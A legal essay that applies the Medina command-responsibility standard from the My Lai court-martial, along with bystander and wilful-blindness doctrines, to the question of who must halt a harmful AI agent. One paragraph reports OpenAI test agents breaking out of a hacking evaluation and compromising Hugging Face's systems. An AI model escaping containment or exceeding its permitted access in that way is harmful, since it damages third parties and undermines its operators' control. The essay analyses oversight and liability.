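# The Medina standard and the duty to halt an AI agent that is causing harm

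## Omissions, operators and AI agents

An AI agent is an AI model joined to a program that lets it carry out tasks with many steps, using tools such as email accounts, files and payment systems. Companies use agents to write software, answer customers and pay bills, often with nobody watching closely. An agent that goes wrong may continue for minutes or hours, and often someone could stop it during that time. If that person knows what is happening and does nothing, is the person or their employer liable for the damage that follows?

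An omission is a failure to act, and the law imposes criminal or civil liability for omissions much less readily than for acts. The Medina standard is a test from military law for omissions by a person in charge of others. It comes from the judge's instructions to the jury in the 1971 US court-martial of Captain Ernest Medina, who was tried for failing to stop the My Lai massacre in Vietnam while it was under way and was acquitted. Under the standard, a commander is criminally responsible for killings by subordinates if he actually knew of them, could stop them and wrongfully failed to act. Doing nothing is legally wrongful only for someone who had a duty to act, and many people who know about a harm and could end it have no such duty.

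### Acts, omissions and bystanders

The common law (the judge-made law of England, the United States and other countries with English legal roots) treats acts, such as pushing a stranger into a river, very differently from omissions, such as sitting on the bank and watching a stranger drown. It does so even though the stranger dies either way and the second death may have been just as easy to avoid. A careless act that injures another person will usually support a claim for damages, but an omission supports one only if there was a duty to act. A bystander generally has no duty to rescue, even when a rescue would be safe and take a few seconds.

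American law students learn this rule in their first year. The Volokh Conspiracy, a blog written by law professors, describes the standard classroom hypothetical, in which an Olympic swimmer stands by while a baby drowns in a puddle, and a real case, *Yania v. Bigan*. Yania drowned in a water-filled trench at Bigan's strip mine, and in 1959 Pennsylvania's highest court held that seeing Yania in danger did not by itself give Bigan a duty to pull him out.

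Few people like the rule, and even its defenders sound uneasy. Scordato defends it in *Understanding the Absence of a Duty to Reasonably Rescue*, but begins by conceding that it is an odd gap in a law of negligence that otherwise demands reasonable care almost everywhere, and that it contrasts starkly with the law in the rest of the world. According to Ashton's *Rescuing the Hero*, supporters consider freedom from a duty to rescue essential, think a legal command to help conflicts with the instinct for self-preservation, and trust religion and morality to produce the rescues that the law doesn't require. Critics, in Ashton's account, have less faith in morality and point to notorious cases in which people looked on and lawfully did nothing. They would require at least the easy rescues.

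Critics of the rule that people have no duty to rescue strangers have had some success. According to a review in Jotwell, an online journal about legal scholarship, a small minority of US states have passed laws that require people to report certain serious crimes, or to rescue someone in danger of death or grave injury when that is easy and safe. Lake argues in *Bad Boys, Bad Men, and Bad Case Law* that courts have since overruled, discredited or reclassified most of the old cases on which the rule rests. That weakens the rule's historical basis more than its current force, since it still applies to strangers in most of the country.

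Bachar (2024) argues for a duty to warn that would fall on "informed bystanders", people who know of a danger that someone else poses to a victim. A person watching an AI agent is in a similar position. The criteria include how certain the bystander is, how burdensome a warning would be, and whether the bystander holds a position of power or has some special capacity. An engineer with a clear alert on the screen and the agent's password to hand would easily meet all of these. But the proposal would change how courts treat such people, and a duty to warn is less demanding than a duty to intervene.

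### The escalator at Davis station

Shortly before five in the morning on February 27, 2026, Steven McCluskey, a 40-year-old carpenter, fell near the bottom of a moving escalator at Davis station in Somerville, outside Boston, and his coat caught in the machinery. *Escalator accident* (Braddish) describes surveillance video in which McCluskey struggles to unzip the coat as it tightens around his neck, then collapses. *Fatal MBTA Escalator Accident Back in the News Amid Probe* (Elevator World, 2026) reports that about twelve people walked past before a passer-by called the emergency number, roughly 18 minutes after the fall. A transit employee stopped the escalator at 5:21. McCluskey died in hospital ten days later.

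The escalator had a red STOP button at the top and bottom, which anyone may press in an emergency. Two riders pulled at McCluskey for a moment before moving on, but for more than twenty minutes nobody pressed either button. *The Law of Stop* (Perez, 2026), a study by a Bar-Ilan University law professor of how legal systems arrange for dangerous machines to be halted, discusses the case in its introduction. Perez picks the escalator because it is about as simple as stopping gets. The danger is visible, recognising it takes no expertise, pressing the button needs no permission, and the stop is generally safe.

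Under the general rule, the riders who walked past had no duty to help McCluskey. Some may not have understood what they were seeing, but even a rider who did, and who stood within reach of the button, would ordinarily have had no more duty to act than the Olympic swimmer.

The Massachusetts Bay Transportation Authority is in a different position, mainly because of its relationship with passengers rather than who could reach the button. It installed and ran the escalator, carried passengers on it for a fare and employed people to look after the station, so it owes passengers a duty of care. Whether it did enough depends partly on what its staff knew. The Post Millennial's *Massachusetts dad dies after getting stuck in escalator* repeats a television interview in which an escalator expert, Robert Cotton, accused the authority of breaching its duty and said, "If somebody had knowledge of it,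 that should've been acted upon it immediately". Cotton was not giving a legal ruling, but he was right to make this conditional on knowledge. A camera recorded the whole event, but that does not prove that an employee was watching. The authority called the death a "terrible accident", while McCluskey's family wants it to accept responsibility. The district attorney's investigation was still open when Elevator World reported on the case in May.

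An earlier death in the same transit system led to a claim of this kind. Helen Jackson, 82, died on an escalator at Boston's State Street stop in February 2009. The authority said that she had gone into cardiac arrest. Her family sued, alleging that the escalator had strangled her when her hair and scarf caught in it, and that the authority "did not do enough to help her" (Claims Journal, 2009). A state inspection had found no defect in the escalator. The claim about help doesn't depend on a defect, because an escalator in perfect order can still trap someone, and its operators must then decide how to respond.

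If such a claim succeeds in Massachusetts, the institution normally pays. A legal analyst for the public broadcaster GBH (2022) explained that an injured passenger sues the transit authority because its employees are generally immune from personal suits over unintended harm they cause in the course of their work. The authority is liable for what its employees do or fail to do. This arrangement is specific to public employers in the state, but the distinction between the person operating a machine and that person's employer will matter just as much when the machine is an AI agent.

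The escalator trapped another person on July 31, 2026, when it caught a woman's clothing. This time a bystander hit the emergency button, Axios (2026) reported, which took about two minutes according to Perez. Between the two incidents, the authority had run a campaign reminding riders that they could stop the machine. One incident is thin evidence that the campaign worked, and even if it did, it did not change what people were obliged to do.

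### Agents, developers and operators

Any passer-by can stop an escalator by pressing a button, but almost none can stop an AI agent. Knowing how an agent is built helps identify who can.

In *Governing AI Agents*, Kolt (2026) compares language models, which produce content on request, to "copilots", and agents, which act towards a goal on a user's behalf, to "autopilots". An agent given a goal such as researching a market draws up a plan and carries it out with search engines, spreadsheets and other tools. OpenAI's first agent, released in January 2025, ordered groceries and booked flights by typing, clicking and scrolling in a web browser. By then, the payments company Stripe had published a framework for letting agents handle money.

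The model inside an agent can't act alone. A model that "sends an email" only produces a request, as Perez explains. An ordinary program, which holds the password to the email account, carries out the request. Whoever controls that program can therefore stop the agent, whatever the model outputs, by cancelling a password, closing an account or cutting a connection. A halt is any step of this sort that ends or suspends the agent's harmful activity while it is going on, from withdrawing one permission to shutting down the whole service.

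Two parties usually share control of an AI agent. The developer (the "provider" in EU law) is the company that trains the model and usually supplies it over a network. The operator (the "deployer" in EU law) is the person or organisation that puts the agent into use and runs it. When a bank buys access to a model and builds a customer-service agent on it, the bank is the operator and the company that trained the model is the developer. In escalator terms, the developer resembles the manufacturer and the operator resembles the transit authority. The comparison is imperfect because an escalator's manufacturer doesn't normally keep a live connection to every machine it has sold.

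A developer that runs its own agent is also its operator. OpenAI held both roles in July 2026 when, as Perez recounts, agents in a test of its models' hacking skills broke out onto the open internet and compromised the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Hugging Face detected the intrusion and stopped it without knowing where it came from. OpenAI traced it to its own agents four days later. A victim can sometimes end an attack, but nobody would say that Hugging Face owed OpenAI a duty to do so.

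The word "agent" can mislead here, because in law it traditionally means a person who agrees to act for another person, the principal. Many rules make principals answer for what such agents do. Kolt borrows from those rules to think about AI agents, which is different from holding that the rules already apply to them. Software can't be a defendant, so when an AI agent does harm, liability has to rest on something that a human being or an organisation did or failed to do.

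### Three duties that are easy to confuse

An operator can be at fault for both acts and omissions. Starting an agent is an act, and if it was careless, because the agent was untested or had access to far more money than it needed, an injured party can base a complaint on that alone. But an operator may launch a well-tested agent with sensible limits and later find it causing harm. In that case the launch was blameless, and any fault lies in what the operator did or failed to do after discovering the harm.

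It is worth separating three duties for this reason:

- a duty not to release a dangerous system,
- a duty to be able to stop the system,
- a duty to stop it once it is doing harm.

Escalators illustrate the difference between a machine being fit to run, people being able to stop it, and someone actually stopping it. The state inspector who found no defect in the State Street escalator was checking whether it was fit to run. In Washington, the problem was riders' ability to stop the escalators. The transit authority's escalators had stop buttons, but Perez relates that officials avoided publicising them for fear of pranksters, and ordered prominent signs only after an escalator had strangled a rider whose clothing caught in it. At Davis station, anyone could have used the stop button, but no one did for more than twenty minutes.

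Proposals for AI regularly conflate these three duties, often under the name "kill switch". The EU's AI Act creates a duty to be able to stop by requiring high-risk systems to have a "stop" button or something similar. A company could meet that requirement and still not press the button while its agent empties a customer's account. Standard security advice for agents, such as granting them only the permissions a task needs and having a person approve important actions, helps prevent the release of a dangerous system, but as Perez points out, it doesn't halt an agent that is already running. The Medina standard concerns only the last of the three duties, which arises once the harm has begun.

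That duty would have many occasions to apply. Perez had two language models from different companies independently classify some 1,400 incidents in a public database of harms involving AI, and kept 1,213 of them for analysis. In about 80% of these, nobody stopped the system, though in some a stop was never possible. Where a stop was possible but didn't happen, cases of informational, economic and social harm mostly had someone with the practical means to intervene but no one with clear legal authority to use them. Cases involving physical harm or agents mostly lacked the means. The database contains only what people happened to report, so the 80% figure doesn't estimate how often AI systems in general run unchecked. It also doesn't show that anyone was at fault, since the people who could have stepped in may have been legally only bystanders.

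### A payments agent

In a hypothetical case, a company uses an AI agent to pay its suppliers' invoices. The company is the operator, and it buys access to the model from an outside developer. One morning the agent starts paying forged invoices at $2,000 a minute.

| Time | Event |
|---|---|
| 09:00 | The agent starts paying forged invoices |
| 09:10 | An automatic alert fires |
| 09:30 | An engineer at the company reads the alert and understands it |
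| 10:00 | The company finishes revoking the agent's access to the payment system, and the payments stop |

Revoking access takes two minutes, and the example doesn't explain why it took until ten o'clock. The engineer may have been waiting for a manager's approval, checking whether the invoices were really forged, or hoping that somebody else would deal with it. None of the money is recovered, so the total loss is $120,000 (sixty minutes at $2,000 a minute). Whose money it was affects who could sue, but not the amount lost.

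## The court-martial of Captain Medina and the test it applied

In the payments example, half an hour passes between the engineer understanding the alert and the payments stopping. Captain Medina's trial was largely a dispute about a similar interval. Soldiers under his command spent a morning killing unarmed villagers, and at some point Medina learned of it and told them to stop. The prosecution and the defence disagreed about how long he had known before he told them, and whether anyone had died in that time.

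### The morning of 16 March 1968

William Eckhardt, the Army lawyer who prosecuted Medina and later taught law, wrote one of the clearest accounts of the day in *My Lai* (Eckhardt, 2000). He plainly thinks Medina knew of the killings early and did nothing, so his inferences need more caution than his timeline, most of which he regards as undisputed.

Medina commanded Charlie Company, an infantry unit that had lost men to mines and booby traps around the village of My Lai. On 15 March, after an emotional memorial service for one of them, he briefed the company on the next day's attack. Intelligence officers wrongly expected a Viet Cong battalion in the village. Medina told his men to burn the houses, kill the livestock, destroy the crops and pollute the wells. He gave no instructions for separating civilians from fighters and keeping the civilians safe. Whether he also told his men to kill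 civilians became the first big question in the case.

Helicopters landed the company at 07:30, after an artillery bombardment, and the soldiers met practically no resistance. Medina stayed on the edge of the village, where he could control the operation by radio. Over the next three hours his soldiers burned houses, raped women and shot villagers in groups, leaving especially large numbers of bodies in a ditch and beside a trail. Eckhardt puts the death toll at about five hundred, though other estimates go as low as 150. Most of the company took no part in the killing, but they didn't protest either.

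At about 08:30 Medina ordered his men to save ammunition. He could have given that order whether he knew what they were shooting at or knew only that they were firing a great deal and nobody was firing back. His Vietnamese interpreter begged him to stop the killing. This plea is some of the most direct evidence of what Medina knew, but Eckhardt doesn't give a time for it. At the trial the jury heard sworn statements from two interpreters. One had asked Medina why the soldiers were killing so many civilians, and he had answered, "Orders", according to *Prosecution Says That Medina 'Chose Not to Intervene' at Mylai* (Bigart, 1971), the first in a series of trial reports for the New York Times.

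Hugh Thompson, a helicopter pilot, was circling overhead with two gunners, Larry Colburn and Glenn Andreotta. When they realised what was happening, Thompson landed between a group of villagers and the soldiers pursuing them, told his gunners to cover him, and confronted Lieutenant William Calley, one of Medina's platoon leaders. He coaxed the villagers out of a bunker and had them flown to safety, and later took a wounded child to hospital. He protested to his superiors, and headquarters then ordered a cease-fire. Thirty years later the Army decorated all three men (Andreotta posthumously) and credited Thompson with saving at least ten lives.

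Thompson had no authority over Calley's platoon, but he had a helicopter, a radio and two armed men willing to back him. He is the closest figure in this story to the bystander who pressed the escalator button in July 2026, though unlike the bystander, a soldier who saw a war crime had a duty to report it.

Medina said that he came across 20 to 28 bodies on a path at 10:25 and immediately ordered a cease-fire. He knew the time because a helicopter was then picking up an American who had shot himself in the foot. His men obeyed the order. That afternoon, when headquarters asked about the operation, Medina asked Calley whether the number of dead was 100 or 200. By then he obviously knew that something terrible had happened, but his question is little evidence of what he knew at nine that morning.

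### From ordering murder to failing to stop it

The Army first charged Medina on the theory that he had ordered the massacre. Calley, whom another court-martial convicted in March 1971 of murdering 22 people, said he had acted on Medina's orders. Eckhardt, the chief prosecutor, came to doubt this theory. In *Remarks of Chief Prosecutor William Eckhardt*, he recalls that everyone remembered a pep talk, but only the men who had killed civilians remembered an order to kill them. Many soldiers had put their guns down.

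In November 1970 Medina took a polygraph test at the request of his civilian lawyer, F. Lee Bailey. Robert Brisentine, the Army's examiner, concluded that Medina was truthful when he denied ordering the killing of civilians or deliberately hinting at it, but untruthful when he denied knowing about the killing before 09:30. To find out when Medina first knew, Brisentine used a "peak of tension" test. He divided the day before the massacre, the day itself and the day after into ninety-minute periods, then went through them one by one and watched for a reaction. According to Eckhardt, the line was flat for the day before, and the needle went off the chart for the period between 07:30 and 09:00 on the morning of the attack.

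Eckhardt treats this as close to proof. A cautious reader might reasonably give it less weight, because a polygraph records bodily arousal, and during those ninety minutes Medina landed in what he expected to be a major battle. The killing also started then, so a man who learned of it only later could well have reacted strongly to the same period.

The jury never saw the polygraph charts because the 1969 Manual for Courts-Martial, the rulebook for military trials, made conclusions drawn from a polygraph inadmissible. A suspect's statements to the examiner were admissible if someone had first warned him of his rights, so Brisentine could testify about what Medina had told him. He said Medina put his cease-fire order at 10:25, but had also said that he might have sensed that "something had gone wrong" as early as 09:30, and that between 09:30 and 10:30 he felt he had lost control of his men.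 The prosecutors believed that Medina had known before 09:00, but the best statement they could use from him went back only to 09:30.

The test also changed the case against him. When the trial opened at Fort McPherson, Georgia, on 16 August 1971, Eckhardt told the jury that Medina had not ordered the killings but "calculatingly chose not to intervene". The charge was still premeditated murder, and a failure to intervene is hard to prosecute as murder. Eckhardt relied on Article 77 of the Uniform Code of Military Justice, the criminal law Congress wrote for the armed forces, which makes a person who aids or encourages a crime as guilty as the one who commits it.

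Inaction counts as aid only in narrow circumstances. The Joint Service Committee on Military Justice's *Punitive Articles*, modern official guidance on the code, gives the example of a security guard who has a duty to interfere with a crime and doesn't. The guard becomes a party to the crime only if the inaction is intended to help or encourage the criminal and does so. The 1969 manual likewise required an aider to share the criminal's purpose. Eckhardt therefore alleged that Medina had meant to give his men "protection and encouragement", which is much harder to prove than that he knew and kept quiet.

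On 17 September, five days before the verdict, the judge, Colonel Kenneth Howard, reduced the charge to involuntary manslaughter. The jury could now convict Medina if he knew of the killings and his failure to control his men amounted to culpable negligence, meaning serious carelessness that disregards foreseeable consequences for other people. It no longer had to decide whether he wanted the killings to continue. The Medina standard comes from this reduced charge. This matters for AI agents because an engineer who leaves a malfunctioning agent running will hardly ever want it to do harm, so a test that required the engineer to want harm would almost never apply.

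### What Medina knew and when

Howard summarised what each side said Medina knew, presenting these as the parties' claims and not his own findings. According to the prosecution, Medina was in or near My Lai from shortly after 07:30, was in radio contact with his platoons throughout, and knew almost from the start that nobody was shooting at his company. The prosecution claimed that between 09:30 and 10:30, if not earlier, he realised his men were killing noncombatants, from what he saw and heard and from his conversation with the interpreter, Sergeant Minh. It said he then let a substantial period pass, during which more people died, before he gave an order that his troops obeyed.

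The defence agreed that Medina was there but said he stayed at his command post, west of the village, for tactical reasons. He believed the women and children would be away that morning. He saw a few bodies and assumed the artillery and helicopter gunships had killed them. The shooting didn't alarm him, because his men had orders to kill livestock and he thought they were advancing through an area full of well-armed enemies. On this account, he called a cease-fire as soon as he understood what was happening, but by then all the victims were dead.

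Much of the evidence fits both versions. A massacre would sound like heavy firing without return fire from outside the village, but so would soldiers killing cattle and shooting into suspected enemy positions. In his closing argument, Eckhardt called it incredible that a captain in continuous radio contact could remain ignorant for as long as four hours. His argument is reasonable, but the jury had to infer Medina's knowledge from how obvious the facts should have been, and the witnesses gave little direct support for that inference.

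After three days of testimony, only one witness, John Smail, had placed Medina at the scene of a killing. Smail said that a member of Medina's command group shot a badly wounded boy, but that Medina was talking on the radio with his head down and might not have seen it. Smail identified the killer as Frederick Widmer, Medina's radio operator, who was probably well placed to know what Medina had heard that morning. Widmer refused to testify, despite a grant of immunity. The first witnesses were hazy about when the mass killings and the cease-fire had happened. One man, who had described soldiers shooting civilians near Medina, had told a lie-detector examiner that the scene might have been a hallucination.

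Eckhardt partly blames the public mood. Most people wanted the affair to go away, and witnesses learned that they could avoid trouble by saying they didn't remember. Even so, on 10 September Howard refused to dismiss the case, ruling that there was "some substantial evidence" for every charge.

### The instruction, element by element

Howard told the jury that a commander is responsible if he actually knows that troops under his control are committing a war crime, or are about to, and wrongfully fails to take the necessary and reasonable steps to make them obey the law of war. He summarized this as "actual knowledge plus a wrongful failure to act". A commander need not see an atrocity, but he has to know about it. Howard said that "mere presence at the scene without knowledge will not suffice", and that the jury could not infer knowledge from the commander's position alone.

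For the purpose of comparing Medina with the operator of an AI agent, it helps to divide the test into five elements:

1. The commander has a duty to control the people doing the killing.
2. He actually knows that they are killing unlawfully, or are about to.
3. He is able to stop them.
4. He wrongfully fails to take the necessary and reasonable steps.
5. People die as a result, after he has learned what is happening.

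Howard's own list for the manslaughter charge had four items: at least 100 Vietnamese were dead, their deaths resulted from Medina's failure to control his men after he learned of the killing, that failure was culpably negligent, and the killings were unlawful. He didn't list Medina's ability to stop the killing as a separate item, but it follows from his references to troops "subject to his control" and to reasonable steps, and the prosecutors accepted it as a condition.

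Nobody seriously disputed the duty. In their brief, which the online archive Famous Trials reproduces, the prosecutors traced it to long military custom and to Army manuals, one of which made a commander responsible for everything his unit "does or does not do". But they distinguished this general responsibility from criminal guilt. A commander whose men commit crimes must answer to his superiors in any case, but he becomes a criminal himself, the prosecutors wrote, only if he knowingly takes part or knowingly fails to intervene when he could. The law can also punish civilians who fail to act when they have a duty to, so Eckhardt went too far when he later claimed that soldiers are the only professionals it can punish for inaction. Unlike the riders at Davis station, Medina had a job that included such a duty.

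Prosecutors rarely have a commander's admission that he knew, and Howard's test did not require one. They could prove actual knowledge with circumstantial evidence, such as what a commander could hear and who spoke to him. But they still had to prove beyond reasonable doubt that Medina knew, not merely that a more attentive captain would have found out.

Medina had a radio, and the shooting ended when he used it, which suggests that he could have stopped the killing. This evidence is weaker if the defence was right that the killing was already over, because the men would have largely finished by the time he gave the order. Even Eckhardt says only that Medina could have stopped "at least a portion" of it.

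The word "wrongfully" means that a commander who knows and has the means to act can be innocent if he has a good reason to wait, or if he tries and fails. Medina telling his men to save ammunition would not have counted as trying, because it was not an instruction to spare anybody. How much a person in charge has to do, and how quickly, is a hard question, but the jury didn't need a precise answer because the prosecution alleged that Medina did nothing at all for a substantial time.

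The last element made it decisive when Medina learned of the killings. Howard had said early in the trial that Medina could not be liable for killings that took place before he was aware of them. Army investigators timed the shooting at the ditch, where between 75 and 150 people died, at about 09:15. If Medina knew by 09:00, as the polygraph charts suggested, he had time to prevent it. If he first knew at 09:30, he was not liable for the deaths at the ditch, and the prosecution had to base its charge of a hundred deaths on other killings. If he first knew at 10:25, there may have been no killings left to charge him with.

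The same arithmetic applies to the payments agent. Of the $120,000 loss, at most $60,000 comes after the engineer understands the alert. If revoking access takes two minutes, a prompt response would have avoided $56,000. Liability for the rest of the loss would need another basis, such as a careless launch.

### Manslaughter, not a war crime

Prosecutors charged Medina with murder, manslaughter and assault, which were ordinary offences under the military code, not with a war crime, although Howard spoke of war crimes in describing the commander's duty. This followed American policy under the Army's field manual on the law of war. Prosecutors normally charged enemy nationals with war crimes, but charged American soldiers under the code for the same conduct.

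Eckhardt goes further and argues that My Lai was not technically a war crime, because the victims were citizens of South Vietnam, an American ally, rather than enemy foreigners in occupied territory. Other military lawyers reject that conclusion, but the dispute made no difference to the charge. If the jury had convicted Medina over the mass killings, the conviction would have been for homicide by omission, under the law of manslaughter. The law of war was relevant because it helped to explain why he had a duty to act.

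### The verdict

The case went to the jury of five combat officers on 22 September 1971. *Medina Found Not Guilty of All Charges on Mylai* (Bigart, 1971) listed the remaining charges as the premeditated murder of a Vietnamese woman, the involuntary manslaughter of at least 100 civilians, and two counts of assault for firing two shots over a prisoner's head. Howard had already thrown out a charge that Medina murdered a child. The jury acquitted Medina of all the remaining charges after 60 minutes according to Bigart, or 68 according to Time magazine.

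Time reported that the vote was thought to be unanimous. One juror, Colonel Robert Nelson, told the magazine that they had all begun by assuming Medina was innocent and waited for the government to convince them otherwise. Juries don't give reasons, so there is no way to be sure which element they found unproven. Given how the lawyers fought the case, it was most likely knowledge. An acquittal on that ground would mean only that the prosecution had failed to prove knowledge beyond reasonable doubt. It would not establish that Medina knew nothing, or that a commander who does know may do nothing.

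Bigart's report from the courtroom makes clear that the case ended in a verdict of not guilty. *Captain Ernest Medina is acquitted of all My Lai Massacre charges* (HISTORY.com Editors, 2009) incorrectly states that the charges were dropped because the judge made an error in instructing the jury. The mistake matters because it suggests that a court found Howard's instruction wrong, which no court did.

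Medina left the Army soon afterwards. His obituary in the Los Angeles Times (2018) quoted him as saying of the massacre, "I have no guilt over it because I didn't cause it". Many people would say the same about something they had failed to stop. But the manslaughter charge rested on the idea that someone with a duty to intervene can cause deaths by doing nothing.

### Paragraph 501 of the Army field manual

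Howard took much of his wording from *The Law of Land Warfare*, the Army's 1956 field manual. Paragraph 501 of the manual dealt with a commander's responsibility for war crimes by his troops, but Howard's text differs from it in places.

| | Paragraph 501 | Howard's instruction |
|---|---|---|
| What the commander knows | He "has actual knowledge, or should have knowledge", through reports or other means | He has actual knowledge |
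| Which crimes | Those his troops are about to commit or have committed | Those his troops are committing or are about to commit |
| What he must do | Take necessary and reasonable steps to secure compliance with the law of war, or punish violators | Take necessary and reasonable steps to secure compliance |
| What makes him responsible | He fails to do so | He wrongfully fails to do so |

Howard left out crimes that were already over and the duty to punish them, so the test deals only with preventing and interrupting crimes. This makes it more directly relevant to halting an AI agent than command responsibility in general. The controversial change, though, was that Howard dropped "should have knowledge".

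The manual did not bind Howard. By its own terms it was authoritative guidance, and where it went beyond statutes and treaties, courts could treat it only as evidence of military custom. The prosecution did not press him to adopt the wider test either. Eckhardt had cited the trial of the Japanese general Tomoyuki Yamashita in his opening speech, and the prosecutors' brief quoted paragraph 501, including the words "should have knowledge". But in the same brief, the prosecutors argued for criminal liability only where a commander knowingly failed to intervene.

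Eckhardt has since explained that his team read paragraph 501 itself as requiring actual knowledge, which they could prove with circumstantial evidence. This reading is strained because it takes "should have knowledge" to mean "has knowledge, as shown by the circumstances", so the phrase adds nothing to the words before it.

Eckhardt's argument from principle is better. Criminal law normally requires both a prohibited act and a guilty state of mind. In a case like Medina's, somebody else did the killing, so the commander did not commit the act. If he also did not know about it, Eckhardt argues, convicting him would be "criminality without personal fault". The argument works against strict liability, under which a commander answers for his troops' crimes however careful he was. It works much less well against a should-have-known test, because an officer who leaves reports of murder unread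 has done something wrong himself.

William Hays Parks took the other side in a 1973 study of command responsibility. In the chapter *The Standard Defined*, he concluded that the tribunals after the Second World War had almost universally asked whether a commander knew or should have known, and that this was still the standard. But he held that a commander who lacked actual knowledge shared the guilt for the killings themselves only if he had shown wanton negligence, a heedless disregard of the probable consequences. Lesser carelessness would make him guilty of a lesser offence, such as dereliction of duty, which carried at most three months' confinement when it resulted from simple negligence.

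Parks describes a case from Vietnam in which an enemy prisoner was shot dead one night within sixty feet of a company commander's position. The commander accepted a report that another prisoner had seized a weapon and fired it. He did not investigate further or report the matter, as standing orders required. A court-martial convicted him of dereliction of duty and of disobeying a general order. Parks doubted that a war-crimes charge would have succeeded. Military law thus had a middle course between full guilt for the deaths and no liability at all. *Time* similarly suggested that charging Medina with failing to inform his superiors might have had better results.

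Telford Taylor, a former Nuremberg prosecutor, was a prominent public critic. Eckhardt's account of his criticism is confusing. In the body of his essay, Eckhardt says Taylor objected that a test of actual or constructive knowledge (knowledge that the law attributes to someone who ought to have had it) was too broad, but in a note he describes Taylor as an advocate of strict liability, who would find any such test too narrow. The note better fits the position that Parks says Taylor argued unsuccessfully at Nuremberg.

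Eckhardt thought the matter should not rest on one judge's wording, and in *Command Criminal Responsibility* (1982) he called on lawyers to bring the international and domestic standards together. In 2000 he still described a clear definition as the last unfinished business of My Lai. By then he had proposed an addition to the official explanation of Article 77 that repeated Howard's instruction almost word for word. His draft also included the phrase "calculated noninterference", which brings back some of the deliberate purpose that Howard's manslaughter charge did not require.

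### What authority the instruction has

A precedent is a decision that later courts have to follow, or at least take seriously. A trial judge's instructions bind only the jury that hears them. They can gain wider authority if the jury convicts and the defendant appeals, because a higher court may then have to decide whether the judge stated the law correctly.

The Court of Military Appeals reviewed Calley's conviction in an opinion reproduced in Famous Trials' *United States, Appellee v William L. Calley, Jr*, and federal courts later ruled on the case. The judges considered, among other things, what the trial judge had told the jury about obeying illegal orders. Medina was acquitted, so he had no reason to appeal and the prosecution could not, and no higher court ever approved or rejected Howard's test. The test therefore has less authority than even a nonbinding appellate opinion, such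 as the one Douglas wrote for an appeals court in *United States v. Howard*, an unrelated Air Force case. That opinion carries a notice that it "does not serve as precedent" because it is unpublished.

Howard's formula is weaker still as precedent because the prosecution itself had asked for a test of actual knowledge, and courts give more weight to a point of law when opposing lawyers have argued it. A later judge may adopt the formula because it seems right, but is free to ignore it. It has lasted mainly because military lawyers kept writing about it, beginning with Howard, who published the instruction in a law journal the year after the trial.

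## What the person in charge must know

Colonel Howard asked the Medina jury whether the captain actually knew of the killings. Other courts and lawmakers have required less than actual knowledge, and the difference matters for AI agents because they can do a lot of damage while nobody is watching. In the payments example, $40,000 left the account between 09:10, when an automatic alert fired, and 09:30, when an engineer understood it.

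The tests below are ordered from hardest to easiest for a prosecutor to meet. They were written for atrocities, and none of them governs software. But lawyers have argued for a century over how much ignorance excuses a person in charge, and most of the same questions arise when a company runs AI agents.

### Actual knowledge

The American preference for requiring actual knowledge is much older than My Lai. After the First World War, an Allied commission proposed to prosecute German leaders who had failed to stop atrocities. Lippman (2001) recounts in *Humanitarian Law* that the American members, Robert Lansing and James Brown Scott, objected because the proposal didn't require proof that an official knew of the crimes and had the power to stop them.

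The 1921 trial of Emil Müller, a German reserve captain who had run a camp for English prisoners of war, shows how the test works. Twice, non-commissioned officers tied prisoners to posts so that they stared into the sun. The German Supreme Court found that the officers had done this on their own initiative and without Müller's knowledge. On another occasion, Müller was present when a sergeant-major berated a prisoner and knocked him down. The court held that Müller had at least tolerated that assault, and he went to prison for six months for ill-treating prisoners and subordinates.

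Few cases are this clear, and prosecutors usually have to prove knowledge from the circumstances. Case Matrix Network, an online collection of international criminal law, reproduces part of a list of circumstances that judges have considered. They include how widespread the crimes were, how fast operations were moving, whether similar crimes followed the same pattern, which officers and staff took part, and where the commander was at the time. Howard's instruction also allowed this kind of inference.

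"He must have known" can express two different tests that are easy to confuse. It can mean that the evidence leaves no reasonable doubt that he did know, which is still actual knowledge. It can also mean that he should have known, which is constructive knowledge, and Howard's instruction excluded that.

A company running agents will probably leave better evidence than Charlie Company did. Medina's jury heard witnesses who could not clearly remember whole hours of the morning. An alerting system can record to the second when an alert fired and who opened it, and engineers tend to discuss problems in writing. These records leave much less to dispute, though they don't prove that the person who opened the alert understood it.

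### Wilful blindness

A wilfully blind person strongly suspects the truth and takes care not to confirm it. American criminal courts generally treat this as equivalent to knowledge. A leading case, *United States v. Jewell* (1976), concerned a driver who drove a car in from Mexico with marijuana in a secret compartment and said he hadn't known what was in it. In *Global-Tech v. SEB* (2011), a patent case, the Supreme Court held that the defendant must both believe that a fact is highly probable and take deliberate steps to avoid learning it.

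Suppose a manager at the payments company suspects at 09:15 that the agent is paying forged invoices, and mutes the alerts to avoid finding out. Under the doctrine of wilful blindness, a court could treat the manager as having actual knowledge from that moment. The doctrine doesn't cover carelessness, so it wouldn't apply if the manager had muted the alerts because they were usually false alarms, or if the company had never set up any alerts because nobody thought about it.

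The Rome Statute, the 1998 treaty that created the International Criminal Court, has a similar test for superiors who are not military commanders. Such a superior is liable if he "either knew or consciously disregarded information which clearly indicated" the crimes, as quoted by Case Matrix Network. Company managers are civilians, so for anyone borrowing a rule for them from international law, this test is a better starting point than the rules for generals. It is nearly as demanding as the Medina standard, because a manager can't consciously disregard an alert they haven't opened.

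### Reason to know

A commander may have relevant information without taking it in. The first treaty to deal with this directly was Additional Protocol I of 1977, which supplements the Geneva Conventions. Under article 86, superiors are responsible if they knew of a subordinate's breach, "or had information which should have enabled them to conclude" that he was committing or about to commit one. *"Reason to know" in the international law of command responsibility* (2022) notes that an earlier draft read "should have known", and that the published debates don't properly explain why the negotiators changed it. The final wording most naturally means that some information must have reached the superior.

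The United Nations tribunal for the former Yugoslavia (the ICTY) applied a shorter test, "knew or had reason to know". Its appeal judges settled the meaning in 2001 in the Čelebići case, about crimes in a prison camp in Bosnia. *Had reason to know standard*, a set of extracts published by the tribunal's successor, the IRMCT, quotes their ruling that a superior has reason to know if he has "some general information in his possession" that would put him on notice of possible crimes. The information can be written or oral and needn't describe any particular crime. The judges gave the example of a commander who hears that some of his soldiers are violent or unstable, or had been drinking before a mission.

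They also held that the commander need not have read the information, as long as somebody had provided it or it was available to him. A Nuremberg tribunal had reached a similar conclusion about Wilhelm List, a German field marshal who claimed to have been away when many reports of killings came in. In a passage the ICTY later quoted, the tribunal held that the reports "charged him with notice of the unlawful killing of thousands of innocent people".

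But the Čelebići judges held that a commander does not commit a crime merely by neglecting to find things out. He is liable only for failing to act on information that he had or could have read. The trial judges in the case of Tihomir Blaškić, a Bosnian Croat commander, had held that a commander could not plead ignorance if it resulted from his own negligence. The appeal judges overruled them on this point in 2004.

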